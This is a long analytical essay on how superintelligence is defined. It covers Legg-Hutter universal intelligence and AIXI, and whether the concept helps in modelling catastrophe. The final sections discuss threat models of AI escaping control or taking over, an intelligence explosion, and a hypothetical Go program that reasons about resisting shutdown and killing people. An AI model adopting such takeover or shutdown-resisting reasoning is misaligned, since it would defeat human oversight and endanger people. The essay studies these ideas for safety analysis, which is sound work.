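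Genewein and colleagues also considered defining ASI by human obsolescence, so that a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. They rejected this definition partly because it sets an even higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people can keep using AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it would mislead readers, because even if people could add nothing to a machine's thinking, they would still be needed to use the machine to produce things they find worthwhile.

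Genewein and colleagues mean all these numbers as illustrations. They treat intelligence as a continuum, based on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance across all computable tasks. They therefore see no need for a sharp threshold, as long as ASI is well above AGI. Their summary describes "thousands" of experts working for years, while the main text describes tens of thousands working for ten years. This difference would matter in a contract, though it hardly matters in a discussion of how AI might get from AGI to ASI.

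| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Margin | One system and its resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | The cleverest person at each | "Far" | One machine; resources unstated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | "Much" | One intellect, possibly on networked computers; resources unstated |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans | "Greatly" | Any intellect; resources unstated |
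| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, unlisted | All humans with the relevant skill | None | One AI system; human use of tools undecided |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, with ten years and 2010 technology | Better results, in a tenth of the time or less | Possibly millions of copies; the machine's budget unstated |

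### One machine, several verdicts

These choices matter most when a machine's abilities are uneven. In an invented example, a system has a score in each of five fields, expressed as a multiple of the best individual's performance. The best individual in each field is four times as good as the median person, and a good organisation is twice as good as the best individual.

| Field | Against the median person | Against the best individual | Against the organisation |
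|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Programming | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chemistry | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Negotiation | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Managing people | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The system beats the best individual in three of the five fields, so it is superintelligent if the definition requires "most fields". Its mean score is 1.6, so it also qualifies if the definition requires 1.5 times the best individual on average. It does not qualify if the definition requires "every field", because it is worse than the best negotiator and much worse than the best manager. It beats the organisation only in mathematics and matches it in programming, but it beats the median person by a wide margin in all five fields.

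The machine is the same in each of these verdicts, and most published definitions don't specify which column to use. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same gap in AI companies' definitions of AGI, where "human" could mean the best person at a task, a random person or an average of all humanity. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the stronger claim that there is no "human level", because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work.

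Anyone who compares AI with the best individual must still decide how to count the fields. If negotiating with customers and negotiating with governments are separate fields, and so are managing small teams and managing large ones, the system may win in only three of seven fields, which is no longer most of them. The choice of average also affects the result. A system that is three times as good as people in one field and a third as good in another has an ordinary mean score of about 1.67, which makes it better than people overall. Its geometric mean, found by multiplying the scores and taking a root, is exactly 1. The five-field system has a geometric mean of about 1.37, so it would fail the test of 1.5 times on average that it passed with the ordinary mean. It is also far from clear what being three times as good as the best mathematician would mean.

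Requiring a system to meet the standard in every field avoids the averaging, but a warning based on that definition may come very late. If the invented system improved evenly until it matched the best manager, it would by then be five times as good as the best mathematician. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, likewise points out that a "human-level" AI at least as good as people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them.

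*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, because the last 20 percent might be easy or might take decades. The same is true of superintelligence. Uneven abilities make it hard to tell how close a machine is to beating people in every field, but they don't make that standard any less coherent.

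### A calculator, a Go program and a million clerks

A pocket calculator is better at long division than any mathematician, but nobody calls it superintelligent. Good's, Bostrom's and DeepMind's definitions all exclude it because it can do nothing else. Wilks thinks Bostrom had to write "many domains" because of machines like this. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "Non-AI". This is a little odd, because they hold that a definition should consider what a system can do, not how it does it, and they give the chess program Stockfish the top narrow rating for outplaying everyone at one game. They seem to have rated the calculator by the kind of machine it is.

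AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is also easy to exclude as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues rule it out by name because it was superhuman in a single domain. Morris and colleagues rated it "Exceptional" but narrow, and rated its successor AlphaZero "Superhuman" but narrow, although AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi. Three board games are clearly not enough, but none of the definitions specifies how many unrelated skills would be enough. Merriam-Webster's definition accepts superiority in "some particular measure", so it would include both AlphaGo and the calculator.

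A harder case is a system no more capable than an average office clerk that runs as a million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one year the copies do ten million years of clerical work, fifty times the working time of 20,000 experts over ten years. If only working hours counted, the copies would easily beat DeepMind's imaginary organisation.

Whether they would beat it depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, another set of notes for readers of Bostrom's book, separates doing the same thinking faster, dividing it among many minds, and doing thinking that people can't do in practice. Ten people looking for a fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, but one person running at ten times normal speed will find it in a tenth of the time. Checking a million invoices is easier to divide, since each copy can take one. In *FAQ*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom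 (1998) called a human-like mind running at high speed a "weak" superintelligence and a qualitatively better mind a "strong" one. Bostrom observed that no amount of speeding up a dog's brain would make it equivalent to a human one. A million fast clerks might likewise never have an idea that takes someone like Newton, though Bostrom admitted that the line between weak and strong may not be clear-cut.

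One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought that having more people helps much less than expected. The world may now have a thousand times as many trained composers as eighteenth-century Vienna, but it doesn't have a thousand Mozarts. Another replied that in science, earlier researchers had made the easy discoveries, so later ones work harder for less. Both explanations fit the historical record. If the first is right, the million clerks could mainly do a large amount of office work, but under the second they might do better than history suggests.

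It is also unclear whether the clerks are one system. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and perform worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". But one clerk could speak for all of them, just as an employee can act for a company without consulting its board. Bostrom's 2014 book allowed for collective superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues accept millions of copies as a single ASI. Morris and colleagues don't settle the question.

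### The models of late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 are a hard case for these definitions. Genewein and colleagues list feats that frontier models can already perform, though at steep cost. One is a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Another is a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The list also includes finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

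AI systems may already have passed DeepMind's test on some mathematical problems. The Navier–Stokes problem had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000, so mathematicians had well over ten years, a good incentive and better technology than that of 2010. About 10,000 AI agents then found their proof in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). A single agent would have needed about a century of non-stop work to put in the same number of hours.

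But the contest differed somewhat from the one in the definition. Mathematicians never formed a coordinated team of tens of thousands to attack the problem, and a model trained in the 2020s can draw on mathematics published after 2010. DeepMind's definition limits what the humans may know but lets the machine learn from later discoveries. Some people may also have helped more directly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Anyone who specified the machine's resources in a definition would have to decide how much such help to allow.

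Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat human professionals on only 41.3% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Despite their success at a few famous problems, the models of late 2026 therefore fall far short of Good's definition and DeepMind's, and almost certainly fail Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest" too. They have a fair claim to meet Bostrom's other wording, "many very general cognitive domains", if mathematics and programming are general enough and two or three such domains count as many.

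Cost makes the verdict even less stable. A run that needs an enormous budget shows what a system can do for its owner, but perhaps not for anyone else. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A model that fails under a tight price limit in 2026 could therefore pass in 2032 with no change to the model itself.

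### The range above the line

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that the word "superintelligence" covers too wide a range of systems. Barnett's examples are a hypothetical GPT-8 and a "Jupiter brain", an AI with as much computing power as could be built from a gas giant. Both might count as superintelligent, although they could differ from each other far more than GPT-8 differs from a person. People arguing about what "a superintelligence" could do may be picturing very different machines without realising it.

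One reply is that a concept can be useful even if its boundary is vague. People can tell night from day without knowing the exact minute when one becomes the other. Similarly, a calculator is clearly not a superintelligence, while a machine that outdid every organisation on Earth at every task within a week clearly would be. Genewein and colleagues take roughly this approach instead of setting an exact threshold.

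That is a good answer to people who complain that the boundary is vague, but Barnett's complaint would still apply even if everyone agreed on an exact boundary, because GPT-8 and the Jupiter brain would be on the same side of it. How much this matters depends on what one wants to infer. Knowing only that a system is above the boundary supports conclusions that hold for every system above it, but not conclusions that depend on how far above it the system is.

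Some claims about superintelligence require only a minimum level of ability. Yudkowsky argues that a machine at least as good as every human and human group in every cognitive domain may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but that no person should expect to know whether its estimate is too high or too low. If he is right, this claim applies to the weakest machine that meets his definition as well as to a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter. The claim does not extend to a machine that meets only a "most fields" definition, because the study of the Sun might be a field in which humans are still better.

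Calling a machine superintelligent is not enough to predict which problems it could solve. That depends on how capable the machine is and how hard the problem is, and the word sets only a lower limit on the machine's ability. Yudkowsky warns against taking much comfort from the fact that such a machine would have limits, since a supernova is not infinitely hot either. Genewein and colleagues caution that progress far beyond AGI would not guarantee a cure for ageing or a way to upload human brains. A Jupiter brain, a computer the size of a planet, might manage either when GPT-8 could not.

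## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and what they can settle

Good, Bostrom and DeepMind's researchers all define superintelligence by comparison with people, so they have to decide which people and which tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid this comparison. Their equation gives any agent a score on a single scale, whether it is a fly, a person or a supercomputer. A superintelligence would then be an agent with a high enough score.

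### One score for every agent

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Goals need no separate definition because rewards can specify them. For example,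 rewarding checkmate makes checkmate the goal.

For the "wide range", Legg and Hutter took every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward people for following it. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

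To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The whole measure is

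Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward π receives in μ, averaged over chance events. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to that environment. Σ denotes the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

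An agent that acts at random gets a low score. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward does better, and it improves further if it remembers more or plans a step further ahead. Even the simplest such program outranks Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because Deep Blue scores almost nothing outside one rather complex environment. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They thought people might score no higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human sense organs.

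### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises this score. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. As observations come in, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them and lowers the probability of the rest. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

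No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots any player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't learned the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

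Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest that produces a given output, one would have to know what all the shorter programs produce, and some of them run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). One can therefore find a short description of an environment without knowing whether a shorter one exists. Even if someone knew all the complexities, AIXI's planning would take an impossible amount of computing.

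In reply to the complaint that Υ is uncomputable, Legg and Hutter say they were offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they had defined randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that followed a rule and still passed. This seems a good answer, because a definition can be exact even if people can only estimate whether something meets it.

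### The choice of reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Defining Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language. Chess has a very short description on a machine with a built-in chess command, and a longer one on a machine without it.

Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. One reference machine gives the environments complexities of 1 and 3 bits, and another gives them 3 and 1.

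| Complexity of the two environments | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 3 bits | 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625 | 0.2/2 + 0.9/8 = 0.2125 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.9/8 + 0.1/2 = 0.1625 | 0.2/8 + 0.9/2 = 0.475 |

A is more than twice as intelligent as B on the first machine, but B is nearly three times as intelligent as A on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two reference machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every x,

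|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c.

The constant c depends on how long a program each machine needs to imitate the other. A c of 100 bits hardly matters to the complexity of a file a billion bits long. But complexity is an exponent in Υ, so a difference of c bits can multiply an environment's weight by 2^c. A two-bit difference was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B, and a 100-bit difference could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

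In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take an AIXI built on one reference machine and describe an environment that gives no reward ever again if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. A second reference machine can put 99.9% of the weight on this environment. Scored on the second machine, AIXI gets at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action gets at least 0.999. They also prove, with a more elaborate construction, that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

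The invariance theorem does limit the harm that a bad reference machine can do to prediction. A program that only watches a sequence and guesses what comes next will make a limited number of extra mistakes, because the data keep correcting it. An agent, however, learns only about the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some routine will mean zero reward for ever. As long as the routine brings reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets the data that would correct the prior. In a game that gives a reward for each correctly predicted bit, it could go on getting one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

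Nobody would choose such a perverse reference machine on purpose, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. A rule that the machine must need only a short program to imitate some respectable machine leaves open which machine counts as respectable. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily universal machines imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that the AI researcher François Chollet's related measure has the same weakness, and also considers settling on one language with as little built-in information as possible.

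Researchers could make Υ exact by agreeing on a reference machine, as they agreed on the metre. But choosing another reasonable machine might change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own weight. That score can be calculated, but only after someone chooses the tasks and weights.

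### What DeepMind's report borrows

Legg and Hutter are also on the team behind DeepMind's 2026 report, which bases its continuum of intelligence, but not a threshold for superintelligence, on their measure. In the report, Genewein and colleagues call their use of the measure "not literal" and place AIXI at the far end of the continuum. It would be hard to derive a threshold from the measure, because no score marks a natural break and nobody knows the human score that a superintelligence would have to exceed.

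AIXI sets an upper limit on how well any learner can use its data, averaged over all computable environments with the same weights. The limit applies to ways of learning, so AIXI should be compared with a training method rather than a finished model. A specialised system could still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, though most of the limits they list don't depend on AIXI. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. An experiment on a living thing can't go faster than the organism's own biology, unless someone can simulate the organism well enough. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and no general method can solve certain problems in logic. These limits are well established, but they rule out very little that people worry about; a machine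 could, for example, take over a country's power grid without breaking any of them.

AIXI is also a strange model of a machine that somebody might build. It considers only computable environments, and since AIXI isn't computable, none of those environments can contain it. It therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, which makes the original theory a poor guide to questions such as whether a machine would protect its own hardware. Recent extensions of the theory try to fix this.

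### Could anyone prove that a machine is superintelligent?

Some computer scientists argue that logic also limits what people can find out about a superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, uses the halting problem to argue that no program can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will harm people. According to Fox's *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the version published in 2021 extends this conclusion to deciding whether a machine is intelligent.

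The argument depends on Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs output for each input. If some programs have such a feature and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the feature. The proof uses a machine that first runs an arbitrary program P, discards the result and then behaves exactly like a superintelligence. The machine is superintelligent if P stops, but if P runs forever, the machine never does anything else. A perfect detector of superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

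Fox objects that this works only if superintelligence depends only on inputs and outputs. If P takes a thousand years to stop, the machine will eventually give brilliant answers, but few people would call it superintelligent. Good's definition requires a machine to beat people at every intellectual activity, and some activities, such as very fast chess, depend on speed. Once speed counts, two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they are superintelligent, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. That doesn't make the question decidable, and Fox thinks it will stay open until someone defines intelligence more precisely.

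Legg and Hutter take the opposite view of efficiency. They point out that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Their score depends only on how an agent responds to what it has observed, not on how long it takes. So if superintelligence were defined as a Υ score above a threshold that some programs exceed and others don't, Rice's theorem would apply, and no general procedure could determine whether any given program was superintelligent.

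Neither result prevents anyone from testing a particular system. As Fox notes, Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every machine, but there can still be a correct answer about one machine. For example, no program can tell for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" once and ends will stop. An evaluator usually has one model and a finite list of tasks with time limits, so they can run the model and record the results. Those results are evidence of how the model will do on other tasks, but not proof. *Can machines think efficiently?* (2025) similarly says that whether one machine beats another on every question is undecidable in general, but that the answer can change when the machines' resources are limited.

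Developers also choose which machines to build, so they don't need to be able to judge every possible one. But their limited understanding of their own models makes this less reassuring. Fox worries that future systems may be so opaque that developers would understand them no better than machines from outer space.

### Exact, but fruitful for what?

Υ is very exact by Carnap's standards once someone has fixed the reference machine. The lack of a threshold need not count against it, since a thermometer has no mark for "warm" either. Unlike temperature, however, Υ cannot be measured directly.

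Υ resembles the old concept of intelligence less than it first appears to. It ranks simple agents sensibly and gives a chess computer a low score, and most people would agree that such a machine lacks general intelligence. But it weights each environment by how briefly it can be described, not by how much anyone cares about it. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play at chess alone adds less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Running a hospital would presumably take far more bits to describe. A general ability would earn rewards in many environments at once, and these small amounts could add up, but nobody can say how the total would compare with the rewards from very simple games. Difficulty doesn't affect the weights either, so an environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does counts as much as a very hard one of the same complexity.

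Υ is weakest on continuity. People wanted the word "superintelligence" partly to ask whether a machine could outwit the people in charge of it. Υ can't settle that question, because nobody knows the machine's score or the people's, and comparing their averages over all computable worlds might not predict who would win in our world.

The measure has been fruitful mainly for theory, where it lets mathematicians prove things about ideal learners, as Carnap hoped a good concept would. It also suggests a way to view current AI. Genewein and colleagues describe training a large model to predict text as a rough approximation of the predicting half of AIXI, to which developers could add planning. They take this as some reason to think that present methods could reach superintelligence without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They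 also say that Universal AI theory has not mainly driven the development of modern AI.

The universal intelligence measure has been put to practical use through less general versions. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the full measure into a test, and remarked that this was "not straightforward". In the C-test, an older, related test, the test-taker supplies the missing item in a series, either at the end or partway through. A typical easy question is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m. The difficulty of a question is based on Leonid Levin's complexity measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length. This complexity measure is computable because one can give up on a program once it has run too long to be the best candidate.

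Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, revived the C-test and addressed the reference-machine problem by using language models, which have absorbed a great deal of human culture, instead of looking for a machine with no built-in knowledge. A list of countries beginning "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia" can then be described briefly as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which a bare mathematical machine could express only at enormous length. Small models can check puzzles that far stronger models can't solve, because the puzzle-setter starts from the rule that the solver has to find.

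Twelve language models took the test, and their success fell as the calculated difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). The certified puzzles also extended about 190 bits beyond the strongest model's ability. This is good evidence that one can grade problems by difficulty before any person or machine has solved them. However, the test only covers finding patterns in lists, and a model could excel at that without being able to run a business or deceive its overseers.

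## Does the concept help in working out how AI could cause catastrophe?

Many people who use the word "superintelligence" in AI safety want to warn about a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A warning is more useful if it comes with a threat model. A sceptic can argue that the word contributes nothing to one:

1. A threat model has to name capabilities, a route and defences.
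2. The word "superintelligence" names none of these.
3. People can describe every known route to catastrophe without the word.
4. The word therefore adds nothing to a threat model.

Few people would dispute that a threat model needs to specify the capabilities that make an AI dangerous. "Superintelligence" covers all capabilities at once, which is hardly more helpful than naming none. Someone told only that an AI is far better than any human at virtually everything still doesn't know which defences to strengthen. The redundancy argument depends mostly on the claim about known routes. Two papers support that claim by trying to describe the danger in narrower terms.

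### Narrow tasks and savants

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) breaks Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence into propositions. A sufficiently intelligent system could gain a large enough technological lead to dominate the world. It would probably gain that lead if its intelligence grew explosively. Such growth could happen if the system worked on improving itself and improvement was easy. Its goals would probably not match ours.

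Benthall points out that a system could do all this without beating people in "virtually all domains of interest". It would need only the abilities that help it improve itself and gain power. Bostrom names six such abilities: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as

dI/dt = O / R.

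Here O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If O rises linearly with I, because the system works on itself, and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But R might rise too, perhaps because the system makes the easiest improvements first. If R also rises linearly with I, growth settles to a steady amount per year and there is no explosion.

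Benthall then looks at prediction, which hacking and manipulation both partly depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, and to get better data it has to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that a system could gain only a limited amount by rewriting its own code, and that people should worry more about who can store and use data.

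Benthall admits that the argument isn't decisive. Steady growth would still take a system past any given level, just later, and a company can keep buying more hardware and data for its system. The limits on prediction may also lie far above human ability. It is also doubtful that Benthall has managed without a general concept. Prediction is useful for persuasion, investment, warfare and nearly everything else, so a system that became much better at prediction in general would start to look like a superintelligence.

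In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that narrow systems will endanger us first. He calls software a "savant" if it greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, as pocket calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold do. He also distinguishes the central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. Stalin, for example, was not superintelligent, but he could kill a million people in two years with the Soviet security apparatus and could not have done so in Switzerland.

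Because people already control dangerous peripheral systems, Sotos thinks that malicious people with savant software can pose almost every threat that a superintelligence could, and can do so sooner. A superintelligence would have to excel at biology, for example, so Sotos expects software that excels at biology to exist first. That doesn't quite follow, because a general system might become good at biology and everything else at about the same time.

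Sotos supports the argument with a calculation. Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). Its median lifespan, the time by which there is an even chance that it has ended, is therefore

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)).

For 3,000 molecular biologists with a one-in-a-million chance each, this gives a median of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P as the 3,001st member would shorten the median by 28 days.

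But few people who fear superintelligence think it would be only about as dangerous as one more biologist. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it would be equivalent to adding 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. In the formula, that cuts civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and likelier than such a machine. If there are already 180,000, Sotos's rough count of scientists with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques, the machine only shortens the median from 3.8 years to 3.0. But with that many people, even without the machine, civilisation would have had only about one chance in seven of surviving from 2015 to 2026, which is some reason to think the assumptions are too gloomy.

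Sotos recommends making dangerous technologies harder to misuse. Suppose this cuts the number of people who could end civilisation from 3,000 to 300. Civilisation's median lifespan then rises to 2,310 years without the machine, but only to about 14 years with it. The machine would then account for a much larger share of the remaining danger, unless the same precautions also worked against it, which Sotos thinks they might.

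### The route nobody listed

Only a malevolent superintelligence could pose the last threat in Sotos's own chart, "New Inventions". People with savant software could pose the others, which are nuclear weapons, engineered plagues, crippled computer networks and, in future, killer robots. Sotos plays down new inventions because a superintelligence would not need to invent a weapon if people had left existing ones unsecured. But the threat matters more as people secure those weapons.

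The redundancy argument is a claim about threat models in general, but it is based only on the routes to catastrophe that people know about. A system that is better at strategy than people may find a route they missed.

Tax authorities have a similar problem. They can ban every dodge they know of and still correctly predict that well-paid accountants will find another, even if they can't say what it will be. Many countries have therefore added a general rule against arrangements that exist mainly to avoid tax. Analysts could use "superintelligence" in a threat model in a similar way, to warn that the list of threats is incomplete and that the system is likely to find the gap.

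On its own, this reply would justify almost any fear, since every list of dangers might be incomplete. It is persuasive only if there is some evidence that the system is a better strategist than the people who wrote the list. It then gives them a reason to prefer precautions that don't depend on predicting how the system would cause a catastrophe, such as limiting what any system can do without permission.

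A sceptic can accept all this and still prefer the phrase "AI whose plans its overseers cannot assess", which seems to identify the problem more directly. It covers a system that outwits its overseers only in finance, and it accounts for overseers acquiring better tools. People could also test whether particular overseers can spot the flaws in a particular system's plans, but nobody can test a system on "virtually all cognitive tasks".

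But the phrase covers too much. It applies to a Go program, because most people can't assess its next move, even though the program is no danger to anyone. Overseers may also fail because a plan is ten thousand pages long or because they have too little time to review it. Hiring more overseers would help in those cases, but it would not help much if the system were better than any available human at the kind of thinking involved. The phrase also leaves out a system whose plan the overseers understand but can't stop.

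People who use the phrase instead of "superintelligence" also give up a prediction. Calling a system superintelligent implies that overseers who can't assess its financial plans would also struggle to assess its plans in biology or politics. The phrase doesn't imply this. The prediction is useful only if abilities in different fields tend to occur together.

### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

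Good's argument for an intelligence explosion seems to require intelligence to be a single measurable thing, which some researchers doubt. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilds the argument without that assumption.

Two capacities replace intelligence. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with even more G. The second, H, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war, and it rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability, and H might be a particular kind of reasoning.

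Let G(x) be the amount of G that a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest amount that x could give to a system it built. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if G′(us) > G(us) and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in each later machine. Suppose the first machine has δ times as much G as we have, where δ is more than 1. That machine can build one with at least δ times its own G, and so on, so that

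G(nth machine) ≥ δⁿ × G(us).

If each machine has 10% more G than its maker, the 49th will have more than a hundred times as much G as we do. H can be more loosely connected to G, as long as a large enough increase in G would raise H to any given level.

No step in this argument mentions intelligence, which helps the sceptic's case. It is also easier to see where the argument might fail. Each improvement might lead to a smaller one. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point. People might also refuse to build the next machine, and Chalmers thinks a lack of willingness is the most likely obstacle. G might also grow without H, so that machines keep getting better at programming but no better at diplomacy or war.

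Chalmers leaves open how far these capacities go together. Many researchers think that a general ability underlies different mental skills in humans, but the same connections might not hold in machines. Chalmers still suspects that enough capacities would rise with G to make the result interesting. One reason is that a brilliant programmer who is bad at diplomacy might be able to build a system that is good at it.

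A threat model can therefore include G and H without using the concept of superintelligence. But someone who expects G to bring skill in science, persuasion, strategy and hacking is predicting a superintelligence, whatever they call it. If G brings only one or two of these, Sotos's "savant" would be a better word.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some philosophers think the usual argument for AI risk contains a mistake hidden by the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce that argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It seems to follow that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival, since it might have goals that are bad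 for us and we could not stop it.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. They think a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In their view, the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

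Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it could work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, yet it never concludes that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a program that could reason so far beyond the game would stop there. They doubt that a program unable to reason beyond the game could threaten humanity, and one that can might reconsider its goal.

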